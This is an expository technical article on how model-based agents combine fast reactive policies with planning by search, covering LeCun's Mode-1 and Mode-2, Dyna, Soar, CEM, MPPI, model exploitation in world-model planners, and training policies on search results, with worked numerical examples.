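# Reactive and planning modes in model-based agents, and how search is turned into a fast policy

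## Two ways for an agent to choose an action

A model-based agent is a robot or program that can predict the results of its actions using an internal model of its surroundings. It can choose an action in two ways. It can search, which means trying out sequences of actions inside the model, comparing the predicted results and carrying out the beginning of the best sequence. Or it can run a trained function that outputs an action directly. Searching takes time, but it can find a good action in a situation the agent has never met, if the model is accurate there. The trained function produces an action almost instantly, but is only as good as its training. Researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and game-playing have long tried to combine the two, often by using the results of search to train the function.

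Parking a car illustrates the basic terms. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the car's position and angle and the positions of the neighbouring cars. An *action* is a turn of the steering wheel combined with pressure on a pedal. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, and a driver who backs into the same garage every evening has a good one for that garage. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, a driver's model predicts that reversing with the wheel hard left will swing the car's nose to the right. The *cost* is a number the agent tries to keep low, such as the distance from the middle of the parking space plus a large penalty for touching another car. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial from a numerical signal, usually uses *reward*, which is cost with the sign reversed.

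A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total cost (or reward) still to come from a given state. For example, a car halfway into a parking space at a hopeless angle has a low current cost because it is close to the middle of the space. But an experienced driver can see that it will have to pull out and start again, and a value function provides this kind of judgement by estimating the cost still to come.

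In *reactive mode*, an agent chooses an action with its policy alone, without consulting the world model or the cost. In *planning mode*, it chooses an action by using the world model and the cost to search over action sequences. A driver parking in their garage at home is in reactive mode and doesn't need to think through the moves. In a tight space in a strange town, the same driver switches to planning mode. They imagine a sequence of moves, foresee a scraped bumper, imagine another sequence, make its first move and look again.

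### LeCun's two modes

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) combines the reactive and planning modes in one agent and calls them Mode-1 and Mode-2. The agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state from sensor readings, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module adds a fixed "intrinsic" cost, which measures the agent's present discomfort, to the output of a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost and so serves as a value function. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The actor produces actions, and contains both a policy and a procedure for optimising action sequences. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

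In Mode-1, an encoder in the perception module turns the observation x into a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and the policy turns the state into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). LeCun writes that the process "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost", though both may run alongside it for learning. The cost module scores the current state and stores the score. The world model may predict the next state, so that the agent can correct the model after observing what happened. The policy can be complex and may, for instance, look up earlier states in memory.

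Mode-2 takes seven steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower F, and the simulation and scoring run again, as often as it takes to converge on a low-cost sequence.
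6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and begins again from the state it then observes.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which can later train the critic.

Control engineers call this loop *model predictive control* (MPC). The agent plans a few steps ahead, executes the start of the plan, then plans again. As LeCun points out, the agent learns its world model and cost function, whereas in classical MPC an engineer writes them down. The design doesn't specify a search method for revising the plan, but LeCun favours gradients where they work, because every module is differentiable. Using gradients, the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost, and adjust all the actions accordingly.

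An agent that acts only in Mode-1 cannot calculate how its cost depends on its actions in the real world. It has to vary the actions and observe what happens, which LeCun calls "slow and potentially dangerous". For example, a driver who learned to park only in this way would damage many bumpers.

### Why an agent would want both

Even if planning finds better actions, LeCun objects to planning all the time because it is "onerous". He stresses that the agent has a single world-model engine, which the configurator can set up for any task, but only for one task at a time. A policy needs only one pass through a network, and the agent can run many policies at once, each specialised for its own set of tasks. This fits the driver who chats with a passenger while backing into the garage but falls silent in the tight space.

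The single engine comes from a hypothesis about brains. LeCun suggests that humans and animals have one configurable world model somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and that sharing it lets knowledge from one task serve another. The argument is weaker for software, because an engineer can run two copies of the same trained network on two processors, and both will contain the same knowledge. Hardware and money then limit how many copies can run at once.

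Time is the harder constraint. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans over compact internal representations, takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. The robot policy in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) produces a batch of 16 actions in 63.9 milliseconds. The tasks and hardware differ, so the exact ratio means little, but 16 seconds per action is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

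Each mode can also improve the other. In LeCun's scheme, the policy is trained to output the actions that planning finds, and the policy's output gives the next search a good starting point.

### Forerunners: Dyna and Soar

LeCun does not claim to have been the first to propose these ideas, and says that other authors had already formulated almost all of them. Two older systems are especially similar to what he describes.

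*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) describes an agent with a policy, an evaluation function that maps states to values, and a learned world model that imitates the one-step behaviour of the real world. The agent uses the model to generate imagined experience, and learns from it much as it learns from real experience. Planning in Dyna therefore means improving the policy, and it never delays an action. In Sutton's words, "no planning intervenes between perception and action". LeCun cites Dyna as an early case of Mode-2 inference over actions, but the fit is loose because, by the definitions above, a Dyna agent always acts in reactive mode and plans in the background.

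Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents that dates from the early 1980s, comes closer to switching between modes. It stores its knowledge as if-then rules. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that some rules propose possible actions, called operators, and others express preferences among them. If the preferences determine a choice, the agent acts. If they don't, Soar registers an "impasse" and opens a separate workspace for deliberation. Laird gives the example of a robot that has no rule for choosing which adjacent room to enter. In the workspace, the robot uses internal models of its operators to simulate each move, evaluates how close the result is to its target room, and forms a preference based on these evaluations.

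Soar then stores the result through chunking, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1986) examined in detail in *Chunking in Soar*. Chunking traces back through the deliberation to find which facts of the original situation the answer depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the answer becomes its action. The next time the same conditions hold, the rule fires and no impasse arises. In *Integrating, Execution, Planning, and Learning in Soar for External Environments*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1990) demonstrated the system on a robot arm with an overhead camera and on a small mobile robot, and listed "the conversion of deliberate planning to reaction" among its abilities. LeCun similarly describes skills as "compiled" into a policy.

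According to Laird, the current version of chunking guarantees that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning that produced it, whereas a neural network trained to imitate the results of search only approximates them, with no such guarantee. To keep this guarantee, chunking needs deliberation that always gives the same result, so Soar doesn't use it when numerical preferences determined the choice. LeCun's planner relies entirely on numerical scores.

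### From proposal to working system

LeCun's paper contains no experiments, so it explains how the pieces might fit together without showing that they do. He calls it a position paper, expects that making the system work "will probably take many years", and lists what it leaves unspecified. The largest gap is the configurator, which is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals. LeCun says he does not know how it would learn to do this.

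Later work filled in parts of the design, starting with the world model. LeCun had proposed a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a compact representation of the next observation without reconstructing the image. According to *VJEPA* (2026), his account of planning with such models was conceptual, and concrete versions that take actions into account came later. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January 2026) described the results of planning with them as "promising yet still limited". Most of these systems had only a planning mode. The system in *LeWorldModel* (Maes and colleagues, 2026), for example, learns to predict the effects of actions but learns no policy, so it has to search for every move.

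*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) presents a JEPA with both modes in one model of about 17 million parameters. Its encoder, world model and policy train together on recorded behaviour. To act directly, the model samples a short run of actions from the policy, executes the first few and samples again. To plan, it alternates between sampling actions from the policy and predicting their results with the world model until it has a set of complete candidate plans. It then adjusts each plan by gradient descent to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal, and executes the start of the best one. Across ten simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5% of the time, against 50.9% for LeWorldModel with a standard sampling search. On four of those tasks, LeWAM averaged 52.5 plans per second, against 1.62 for LeWorldModel.

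So the two modes can share one small network, and planning doesn't have to take 16 seconds. The main comparison sets LeWAM against a different planner, so it doesn't measure how much planning adds to LeWAM's own policy. LeCun wanted the policy to learn from the agent's own searches, but Fu and colleagues trained theirs on recorded actions, so their system has both modes but doesn't turn planning into a fast policy.

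### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Reinforcement learning has an older division between *model-free* methods, which learn from real experience alone, and *model-based* methods, which also use a model of the world. A model-based agent doesn't have to act in planning mode, because it can use its model only during training, as the Dreamer agents do. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined sequences of states, then produces actions directly when the agent has to act. The second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), could simulate 2,500 of these sequences in parallel on one graphics processor because it did not have to generate images. The third version, presented by Hafner and colleagues (2023) in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. Dreamer's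 predecessor PlaNet also learned a world model, but it acted in planning mode, using the model for MPC at every step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes Dreamer's approach by calling it "background planning".

Dreamer acts reactively, without comparing possible futures, but it still uses part of its world model after training. Its policy reads an internal state that combines the latest observation with a running memory. As the equations in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) show, part of the world model updates that memory from the previous state and action. Maes and colleagues' claim that agents trained in imagination no longer need the world model once training ends is therefore slightly too strong for Dreamer.

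The comparison with psychology is a second source of confusion. LeCun named his modes by analogy with System 1 and System 2, terms the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised for fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. Roboticists had already drawn the same parallel. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) likened running a trained network to a System 1 response and suggested distilling slow System 2 procedures into such networks. The analogy captures only the difference in speed and perhaps the fact that people can attend to only one hard problem at a time. Kahneman's terms distinguish kinds of human thought, partly by whether they are conscious, while LeCun's modes differ in which modules they use. LeCun says he did not design the architecture as a model of human or animal minds, and he calls his parallels with the brain "somewhat speculative". We can therefore infer little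 about a trained policy's errors from findings about human intuition, such as its typical biases.

Robotics companies have since given the same labels a different meaning. In Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, "System 2" is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that interprets the camera image and a spoken or written command 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a vector of numbers to "System 1", a network with 80 million parameters that outputs movements 200 times a second. GR00T N1 has a similar division, with the two systems running 10 and 120 times a second, and its paper cites Kahneman as the inspiration. *Fast-in-Slow*, a paper on robots of this type, describes the usual arrangement as a vision-language model for high-level decisions and a separate action module for real-time control.

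Neither Helix nor GR00T N1, as their makers describe them, searches over predicted costs. Figure trained Helix by regression on about 500 hours of behaviour recorded while people operated the robots remotely. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA used video-prediction models only to generate training data beforehand, turning 88 hours of recordings into 827 hours of synthetic data. GR00T N1's action module runs four times for each batch of actions, turning random noise into a movement step by step. Each step only brings the output closer to the kind of action found in the training data, and none checks where the action would lead, so the repetition isn't deliberation. In LeCun's terms, the slow and fast networks in each system form a single Mode-1 policy whose parts run at different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's next version, which adds a small network called "System 0" beneath the other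 two to handle balance and contact a thousand times a second.

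## Searching for the lowest-cost actions

LeCun's design leaves the search method open, and engineers have several to choose from. Most of them minimise a total cost of this form:

F = c(s[1], a[0]) + c(s[2], a[1]) + … + c(s[H], a[H−1]) + V(s[H])

H is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the plan. The one-step cost c can penalize effort as well as bad states. The world model supplies the states, so the search can change only the actions. V, the value function's estimate for the state in which the plan ends, is the only term that accounts for what happens after the last step.

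### A worked example

Suppose the state s is a position on a line, the target is 0, and each action a moves the agent to s' = s + a. Each step has cost s'² + a², which increases with the agent's new distance from the target and the size of the move. The agent starts at s = 10 and plans two steps, with no V.

We can solve this by working backwards. Once the agent has reached s[1], the second step costs (s[1] + a[1])² + a[1]². This is lowest at a[1] = −s[1]/2, where it equals s[1]²/2. The whole plan therefore costs

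(10 + a[0])² + a[0]² + (10 + a[0])²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3(10 + a[0]) + 2a[0] = 0, so a[0] = −6. The agent moves to 4, and the second action, −2, takes it to 2. The total cost is 16 + 36 + 4 + 4 = 60.

From any other starting point s, the same calculation gives a first action of −0.6s. This formula is a policy, and an agent can use it to get the search's result with one multiplication. When the world model is a neural network, there is usually no such formula, so researchers train a second network to approximate the search's results.

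Under MPC, the agent executes −6, arrives at 4 and plans two steps again. The new plan begins with −2.4 instead of the old plan's −2 because it extends one step further. A good value function has the same effect as a longer horizon. Over an infinite horizon, the lowest total cost from s is about 0.618s², and the best action is about −0.618s. A one-step plan gives −0.5s without V, but with V(s) = 0.618s² it gives the same −0.618s as the infinite horizon.

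### Gradient descent on the actions

When there is no formula, a planner can start from a guess and improve it. Gradient descent does this in five steps:

1. Choose a starting plan, such as all zeros.
2. Run the plan through the world model and add up the cost F.
3. Work backwards through the model's calculations to find how F would change with each action.
4. Change every action slightly in the direction that lowers F.
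5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until F stops falling or time runs out.

In the example, the plan (0, 0) has a cost of 200 and a gradient of (40, 20), so the first action affects the cost twice as strongly as the second. With a step size of 0.1, the next plan is (−4, −2), which has a cost of 72. Two more updates give (−5.2, −2.4), with a cost of 61.6, and (−5.6, −2.4), with a cost of 60.48, close to the minimum of 60. With a step size of 0.3, the updates would overshoot the minimum by more each time.

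The cost in this example forms a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. With a neural network, the cost can have many dips, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. The gradients can also be unreliable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that a world model is trained only to predict the next state, so there is no particular reason for its gradients to be well behaved.

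Experiments differ on how much this matters. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent planned worse than the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradients. The paper's world model predicts features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) compared the cross-entropy method with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and got mixed results with LeWorldModel. Adam succeeded in 94.7% of trials at navigating between two rooms, against 84.0% for the cross-entropy method. Both succeeded in 74.0% of trials at moving a cube with a robot arm. When a two-jointed arm had to reach a pose precisely, Adam succeeded in 66.0% of trials and the cross-entropy method in 80.3%. Adam tried a third as many plans, but each one also needed a backward pass through the model.

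### Sampling plans: CEM and MPPI

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) works by trial and selection:

1. Draw a set of candidate plans from a normal distribution, at first centred on zero.
2. Run each candidate through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, known as the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites, then draw again.

After the last round, the planner returns the mean. Suppose it draws three candidates in the worked example: (0, 0), (−8, 0) and (−4, −4). The last two have a cost of 72 each and become the elites. Their mean is (−6, −2), which happens to be the best plan.

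Averaging the elites can produce a bad plan. If one elite passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their mean runs into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but not necessarily the better one. *LeWorldModel* warns that CEM may miss the global optimum and becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) uses graded weights instead of a cut-off between elites and the rest. The planner adds random noise to its current plan to produce candidates, then computes the cost Fᵢ of each. Candidate i gets a weight proportional to exp(−Fᵢ/λ), and the weighted average of the candidates becomes the new plan. The constant λ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favor low-cost plans. With the three candidates above and λ = 100, the weights are 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44, and the new plan is about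 (−5.3, −1.8). With λ = 10, the highest-cost plan, (0, 0), has almost no weight and the average is again (−6, −2). After the agent takes the first action, the planner can shift the rest of the plan forward and continue from there.

These methods suit continuous actions such as steering angles or joint movements. For discrete choices such as chess moves, planners usually search a tree of possibilities.

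### How TD-MPC2 shortens the search

TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning agent for continuous control, gives MPPI two kinds of help: a policy that suggests plans and a value function that scores their ends. Both come from the agent's own training. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe a planner that works as follows:

1. Encode the current observation as a compact state.
2. Run the policy inside the world model to generate some candidate plans, and add them to the randomly sampled ones.
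3. Predict the reward at each of three steps and the value at the end.
4. Update the sampling distribution as in MPPI, and repeat for six rounds.
5. Execute the first action and plan again.

Because TD-MPC2 predicts rewards, it maximises its score:

J = r[0] + γr[1] + γ²r[2] + γ³Q

Here Q is the value at the end of the plan, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the value function, the plan needs only three steps, just as an exact V made one step enough in the worked example. The policy's suggestions help most when there are many joints to control, because random joint movements rarely produce a useful motion.

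Even so, with 512 candidates, six rounds and three steps, TD-MPC2 makes 9,216 model evaluations for every action. Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, uses gradients instead of MPPI. It takes five plans from the policy and improves each with one gradient update, which needs 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations, plus the backward passes. On 24 control tasks, it performed significantly better than the underlying policy. When that policy was strong, Dream-MPC achieved the best results of the methods they compared. A good proposal can therefore replace most of the search, but this requires a trained policy.

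### The work behind one decision

A planner that starts without a proposal needs many more predictions. In PushT, a simulated task, a pusher slides a T-shaped block into a target pose. LeWorldModel's planner runs CEM for 30 rounds of 300 candidates, each five model steps long, so one plan takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. Each model step covers five commands to the pusher, and the agent executes all 25 commands before planning again, so the search makes 1,800 predictions per command.

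The table below compares this with other visual world models that use CEM. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, as a comparison.

| World model | Candidates × rounds × steps | Predictions per plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, PushT | 300 × 30 × 5 | 45,000 | under 1 second |
| LeWorldModel, other tasks | 300 × 10 × 5 | 15,000 | under 1 second |
| DINO-WM | same setup as LeWorldModel | same | up to 48 times LeWorldModel's |
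| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 × 10 × 1 | 8,000 | 16 seconds |
| Cosmos | 80 × 10 × 1 | 800 | 4 minutes |

The slowest planner makes the fewest predictions. Dividing planning time by the number of predictions gives about 0.3 seconds per prediction for Cosmos, 2 milliseconds for V-JEPA 2-AC and less than 0.03 milliseconds for LeWorldModel. These are averages over candidates that a graphics processor evaluates in parallel, and the hardware differs, but the size of the representation clearly affects speed. LeWorldModel encodes an image in about 200 times fewer tokens (the units of data the network processes) than DINO-WM.

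V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one action ahead because its predictions become less accurate over longer sequences and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot therefore needs pictures of the object in its grip and of the object near its destination as intermediate goals. With these pictures, V-JEPA 2-AC placed a cup correctly in 8 of 10 trials in one laboratory, while the Cosmos planner never did. Cosmos took four minutes per action, so one attempt took more than an hour.

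All these planners simplify the general cost formula to the distance between an encoded picture of the goal and the predicted final state. Sommer and Schilling show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that this distance is meaningful. Stretching one axis of the representation, and adjusting the model to match, leaves every prediction equally accurate but can reverse which of two goals is closer. Walls cause a similar problem, because two points on either side of a wall can be close together in the representation but a long walk apart. More search doesn't help when the cost is wrong. In the two-room task with goals 100 steps away, CEM with LeWorldModel succeeded 13.3% of the time using distance and 73.0% using a learned value function.

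### Why a longer search can find a worse plan

The world model can also be wrong, and then a better search may lead to a worse outcome. Suppose each action in the worked example actually moves the agent twice as far as the model predicts, so s' = s + 2a. The planner runs gradient descent on the wrong model, and the agent carries out the plan without replanning.

| Updates | Plan | Predicted cost | Real cost |
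|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | (−4, −2) | 72 | 28 |
| 2 | (−5.2, −2.4) | 61.6 | 60 |
| 3 | (−5.6, −2.4) | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| Many | (−6, −2) | 60 | 80 |

The predicted cost falls with every update, but the real cost falls only once and then rises. The planner cannot detect this rise because it has access only to the predictions.

The error in this example is constant. A neural network's errors vary from action to action, and search favours the actions whose cost the network underestimates. In *model exploitation*, the search settles on actions that look good only because the world model or the value function is wrong about them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by defining the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's "optimism". An update that lowers the predicted cost can lower the true cost, raise the optimism, or both. Once the true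 cost is as low as it can get, an update can lower the predicted cost only by raising the optimism. A stronger optimiser reaches this point sooner and then raises the optimism further.

Liu and colleagues measured this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From 720 saved states, they ran a gradient planner for up to 90 updates and executed its plans. The actual distance from the goal, measured in the model's representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 updates. It was 22.8 after 30 updates and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. When they used the model to rank eight of these optimised plans, its top-ranked plan was the best one 12.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. With eight action sequences from recorded behaviour, the figure was 27.0%. So the model was still useful for separating good plans from bad ones, but not among plans that a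 long search had already fitted to its errors.

CEM has the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the plan CEM had found after each round of search, without replanning. On Wall, a task in which the agent must go through a door to reach another room, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and 28% after 60. As the search narrowed, the candidates differed less in true cost, so the model's errors increasingly determined which ones survived. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

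Wall is an extreme case, partly because of a fault in its training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimates the effect of actions on position by half. This is the same error as in the table above. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

Other tasks showed smaller effects. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier round had solved. The final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of such problems in seven combinations, and on 8% or less in the other six. Two DINO-WM planners had no such failures. Searching longer can therefore make a plan worse, but how often it does so varies widely between combinations.

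Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan, because each new plan starts from the state the agent has actually reached. In the worked example with the doubled movement, an agent that replans after every action goes from 10 to −2, then to 0.4 and −0.08. On Wall, CEM reached 88% success by its second plan when each search stopped after 10 rounds. A test that reports only success with replanning can therefore hide many bad plans.

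### The PushT study of October 2026

Chen (2026), *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, used a small network with 1,505 parameters to improve plans. For each number in a plan, the network receives the gradient and a few other quantities, and outputs how much to change that number. It learned by imitating an optimiser's improvements. The title suggests a general result about extra search, but the world models were LeWorldModel's published predictor for PushT and a related one with the same image encoder.

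The main experiment used eight scenes with each of the two predictors, giving 16 cases. In each case Chen replayed the same first ten commands, so that every comparison started from the same state, history and unfinished plan. The next search got 4, 8 or 12 updates, and all later searches got 8. The agent had 50 commands in total to reach the goal.

The agent succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates, and 7 cases with 12 updates. Extra updates turned no failures into successes, and both cases that went from success to failure came from scene 18651. With the published predictor, 4 updates produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the agent succeeded at command 25. With 8 or 12 updates, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, but the agent failed. With the related predictor, the agent succeeded after 4 or 8 updates, at a predicted cost of 21.7, but failed after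 12 updates, when the predicted cost was 7.5.

This is very little evidence, because the results changed in only one of eight scenes and the two predictors are too similar to count as independent tests. If extra updates made no difference on average, a single changed scene would be as likely to get worse as better. Chen also could not identify the cause. The predictor may have been wrong about contact with the block, but the distance measure, the short horizon or the later searches could equally be responsible. Chen concludes that one example cannot support a general mechanism.

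The larger test by Tian and colleagues suggests that the problem is uncommon on PushT. With LeWorldModel, CEM's final plan failed on 15 of the 178 problems that some round had solved. With DINO-WM, it failed on none of the 46 that some round had solved. Those tests used a different optimiser and executed plans in full, so they don't establish how often Chen's network would go wrong.

Chen also compared four controllers on 16 other scenes that had not been used to choose the controllers' settings. Each controller replanned after every five commands. iCEM is a version of CEM that reuses good samples from earlier rounds, and LePlanner is a larger learned planner that other researchers had released. The times are totals over all 16 scenes, including failures.

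| Controller | Scenes solved | Planning and image encoding | Commands used |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCEM, adapted | 2 | 49.3 s | 725 |
| Adam | 7 | 218.4 s | 621 |
| Chen's network | 8 | 59.1 s | 603 |
| LePlanner | 16 | 5.7 s | 243 |

Before the test, Chen decided that the small network should solve at least three more scenes, on balance, than both Adam and iCEM, without taking longer than either. It met neither requirement, beating Adam by only one scene and taking about 20% longer than iCEM. LePlanner solved every scene in a tenth of the time.

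The comparison doesn't show which part of LePlanner caused the difference, because the controllers also differed in size, training and objective. Chen could not rule out that some of the scenes were in the published models' training data. The iCEM result is a poor guide to CEM in general. In a trial on two scenes, CEM with LeWorldModel's usual settings solved both when it executed all 25 commands of each plan. It solved neither when it replanned every five commands and received three past images instead of one, although it tried ten times as many plans in total.

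### Remedies for model exploitation

The simplest remedy is to search less. On Wall, stopping CEM at a round chosen using separate problems raised success from 39% to 56%. Liu and colleagues start from plans that a trained network proposes, make only a few gradient updates, and add a penalty for moving away from the proposal. In their maze, choosing the best of 100 proposals and making no updates left the robot closer to its goal than gradient search from random plans did with any number of updates they tested.

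Limiting the actions can keep a search within the range covered by the model's training data. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner limits each action to a movement of at most about 13 centimetres, because larger movements are rare in that model's training data. But actions within the range can still form a sequence that the data doesn't cover. When Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range of the training data, success on the Wall task rose from 39% to 52%, but it fell from 64% to 61% on a task with a cube and from 77% to 70% on the two-room task.

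A planner can also penalise uncertainty by using an *ensemble* of several separately trained networks. The networks tend to agree about situations like those in their training data and disagree about others, so adding their disagreement to the cost steers the search towards familiar situations. On Wall, an ensemble of five predictors reached 61%. Dream-MPC applies the same idea to values by subtracting a small penalty that grows with the disagreement among several value functions. This is useful because a search can exploit an overestimated value as easily as a wrong prediction. Ensembles can't catch an error that all their members share, such as one caused by faulty data.

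Tian and colleagues proposed a check that needs only one world model. They train a small second network to estimate the action that connects two consecutive states. During the search, this network estimates actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match these estimates. In the models they studied, each step covers five commands, and many different sets of five lead to the same next state, so the check compares only their sum. It raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely went on to fail problems they had already solved, and success with DINO-WM in a simple maze fell from 100% to 92%. They therefore recommend first executing plans from successive search rounds on about 50 problems to see whether a planner needs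 the check.

All of these methods leave the world model's errors in place. Engineers can correct them by training the model on the actions that planning produces. Sommer and Schilling did this after finding that LeWorldModel predicted successful grasps when the robot's gripper had missed the cube. They ran their learned planner, recorded what happened, retrained the model on those recordings and then retrained the planner. Success on the cube task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another world model. The gain with PLDM is more convincing, because LeWorldModel's initial success rate left little room for improvement.

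*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* describes a method that does not need recordings of executed plans. For each training example, it finds the small change to the state or action that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model on the altered example. This made the cost surface smoother and gradient planning more stable. However, the method covers only errors close to the existing data, whereas recordings of executed plans show the model errors that a particular planner exploits. Retraining on such recordings reduced this exploitation but did not end it, and Sommer and Schilling leave open the question of when it will return.

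## Training a policy on the results of search

After acting on a plan, an agent normally discards it and searches again the next time it meets a similar situation. LeCun proposes training the policy on each result instead:

1. In planning mode, search for the lowest-cost action sequence, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T].
2. For each state s[t] along the plan, run the policy to get its own action, A(s[t]).
3. Adjust the policy's parameters to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), a measure of how much the two actions differ.

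After training on the results of many searches, the policy should output roughly what a search would have found. LeCun does not specify D, the measure of the difference between the policy's output and the search result. The simplest choice is the squared difference.

In the worked example, a search from s = 10 gives the policy two training examples, the action −6 at state 10 and the action −2 at state 4. Suppose the policy is A(s) = −ks, with one adjustable number, k. A least-squares fit gives k ≈ 0.59, slightly below the correct 0.6. The second example causes the error, because −2 is the best action at 4 only if one step remains, and an agent that replans there chooses −2.4. Training only on the first action of each plan gives exactly 0.6. Another solution is to give the policy the number of remaining steps as an input.

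LeCun calls this "amortized inference". It is amortized because the computation spent on search during training is spread over many fast decisions later. The word "inference" fits because LeCun treats actions as unknown variables and planning as finding the values that minimise a cost function. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to work on statistical models such as the variational autoencoder, which generates images from short hidden codes and needs a good code for every training image. Optimising the codes for 1,024 images took 8 seconds, while a trained encoder network produced codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. For a simulated humanoid with 17 motor torques, a policy was about 1,000 times faster than optimising each action with Adam.

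### The amortisation gap

The policy's action is usually a little worse than the search's. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest predicted total cost of any plan that starts in state s with action a. The *amortisation gap* is

gap(s) = Q(s, A(s)) − Q(s, ǎ[0])

In the worked example, Q(s, a) = 0.6s² + 2.5(a + 0.6s)². The first term is the cost of the best plan, and the second is the gap. At s = 10, a policy that outputs −5 instead of −6 has a gap of 2.5, because the best plan that starts with −5 has a cost of 62.5 instead of 60.

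*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) defined the amortisation gap for image codes and separated it from the "approximation gap". The approximation gap is the shortfall that remains even after optimising each image's code individually, because the permitted codes are too simple. On a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with fewer colours, the amortisation gap was 37.5 and the approximation gap 14.8, in the same units. On images of clothing, a larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap from 4.2 to 3.1, so part of the gap was due to the encoder's size.

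A small gap doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the gap compares only predicted costs. In the earlier variant, every action moves the agent twice as far as the model predicts. The search chooses −6, which carries the agent from 10 past the target to −2, while −5 carries it exactly to 0, so the policy with a gap of 2.5 does better than the search. The measured gap can also be negative if the search stops early or settles on a poor plan.

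### Copying the answer or lowering the cost

Amos divides training losses into two families. A *regression-based* loss compares the policy's output with the search's answer:

L_reg = average over states of (A(s) − ǎ(s))²

An *objective-based* loss uses the cost of the policy's output, and needs no searched answer:

L_obj = average over states of Q(s, A(s))

In practice, a value function or the policy's own later actions supply the part of Q that comes after the first step.

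The two losses are equivalent in the worked example, where the gap is always 2.5 times the squared error. They differ when errors of the same size raise the cost by different amounts. Suppose that any move longer than 6.5 overloads the motor and adds 100 to the cost. The best first action is still −6. Outputs of −5.4 and −6.6 both miss it by 0.6, so they have the same squared error, but the gap is 0.9 for the first and 100.9 for the second. A policy that can't avoid small errors should therefore aim a little short of −6, but training on squared error doesn't favor this.

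Objective-based training works in four steps:

1. Run the policy in a state s to get an action.
2. Predict the next state with the world model and add up the cost, including the value function's estimate of what follows.
3. Work backwards through the cost, the world model and the policy to find how the total would change with each of the policy's parameters.
4. Change the parameters slightly to lower the total, and repeat from other states.

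With the policy A(s) = −ks, a training state of s = 1 and the exact value function s²/2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves k from 0 to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 0.6, without any search. Dreamer, whose policy Sommer and Schilling describe as amortised, belongs to this family of methods.

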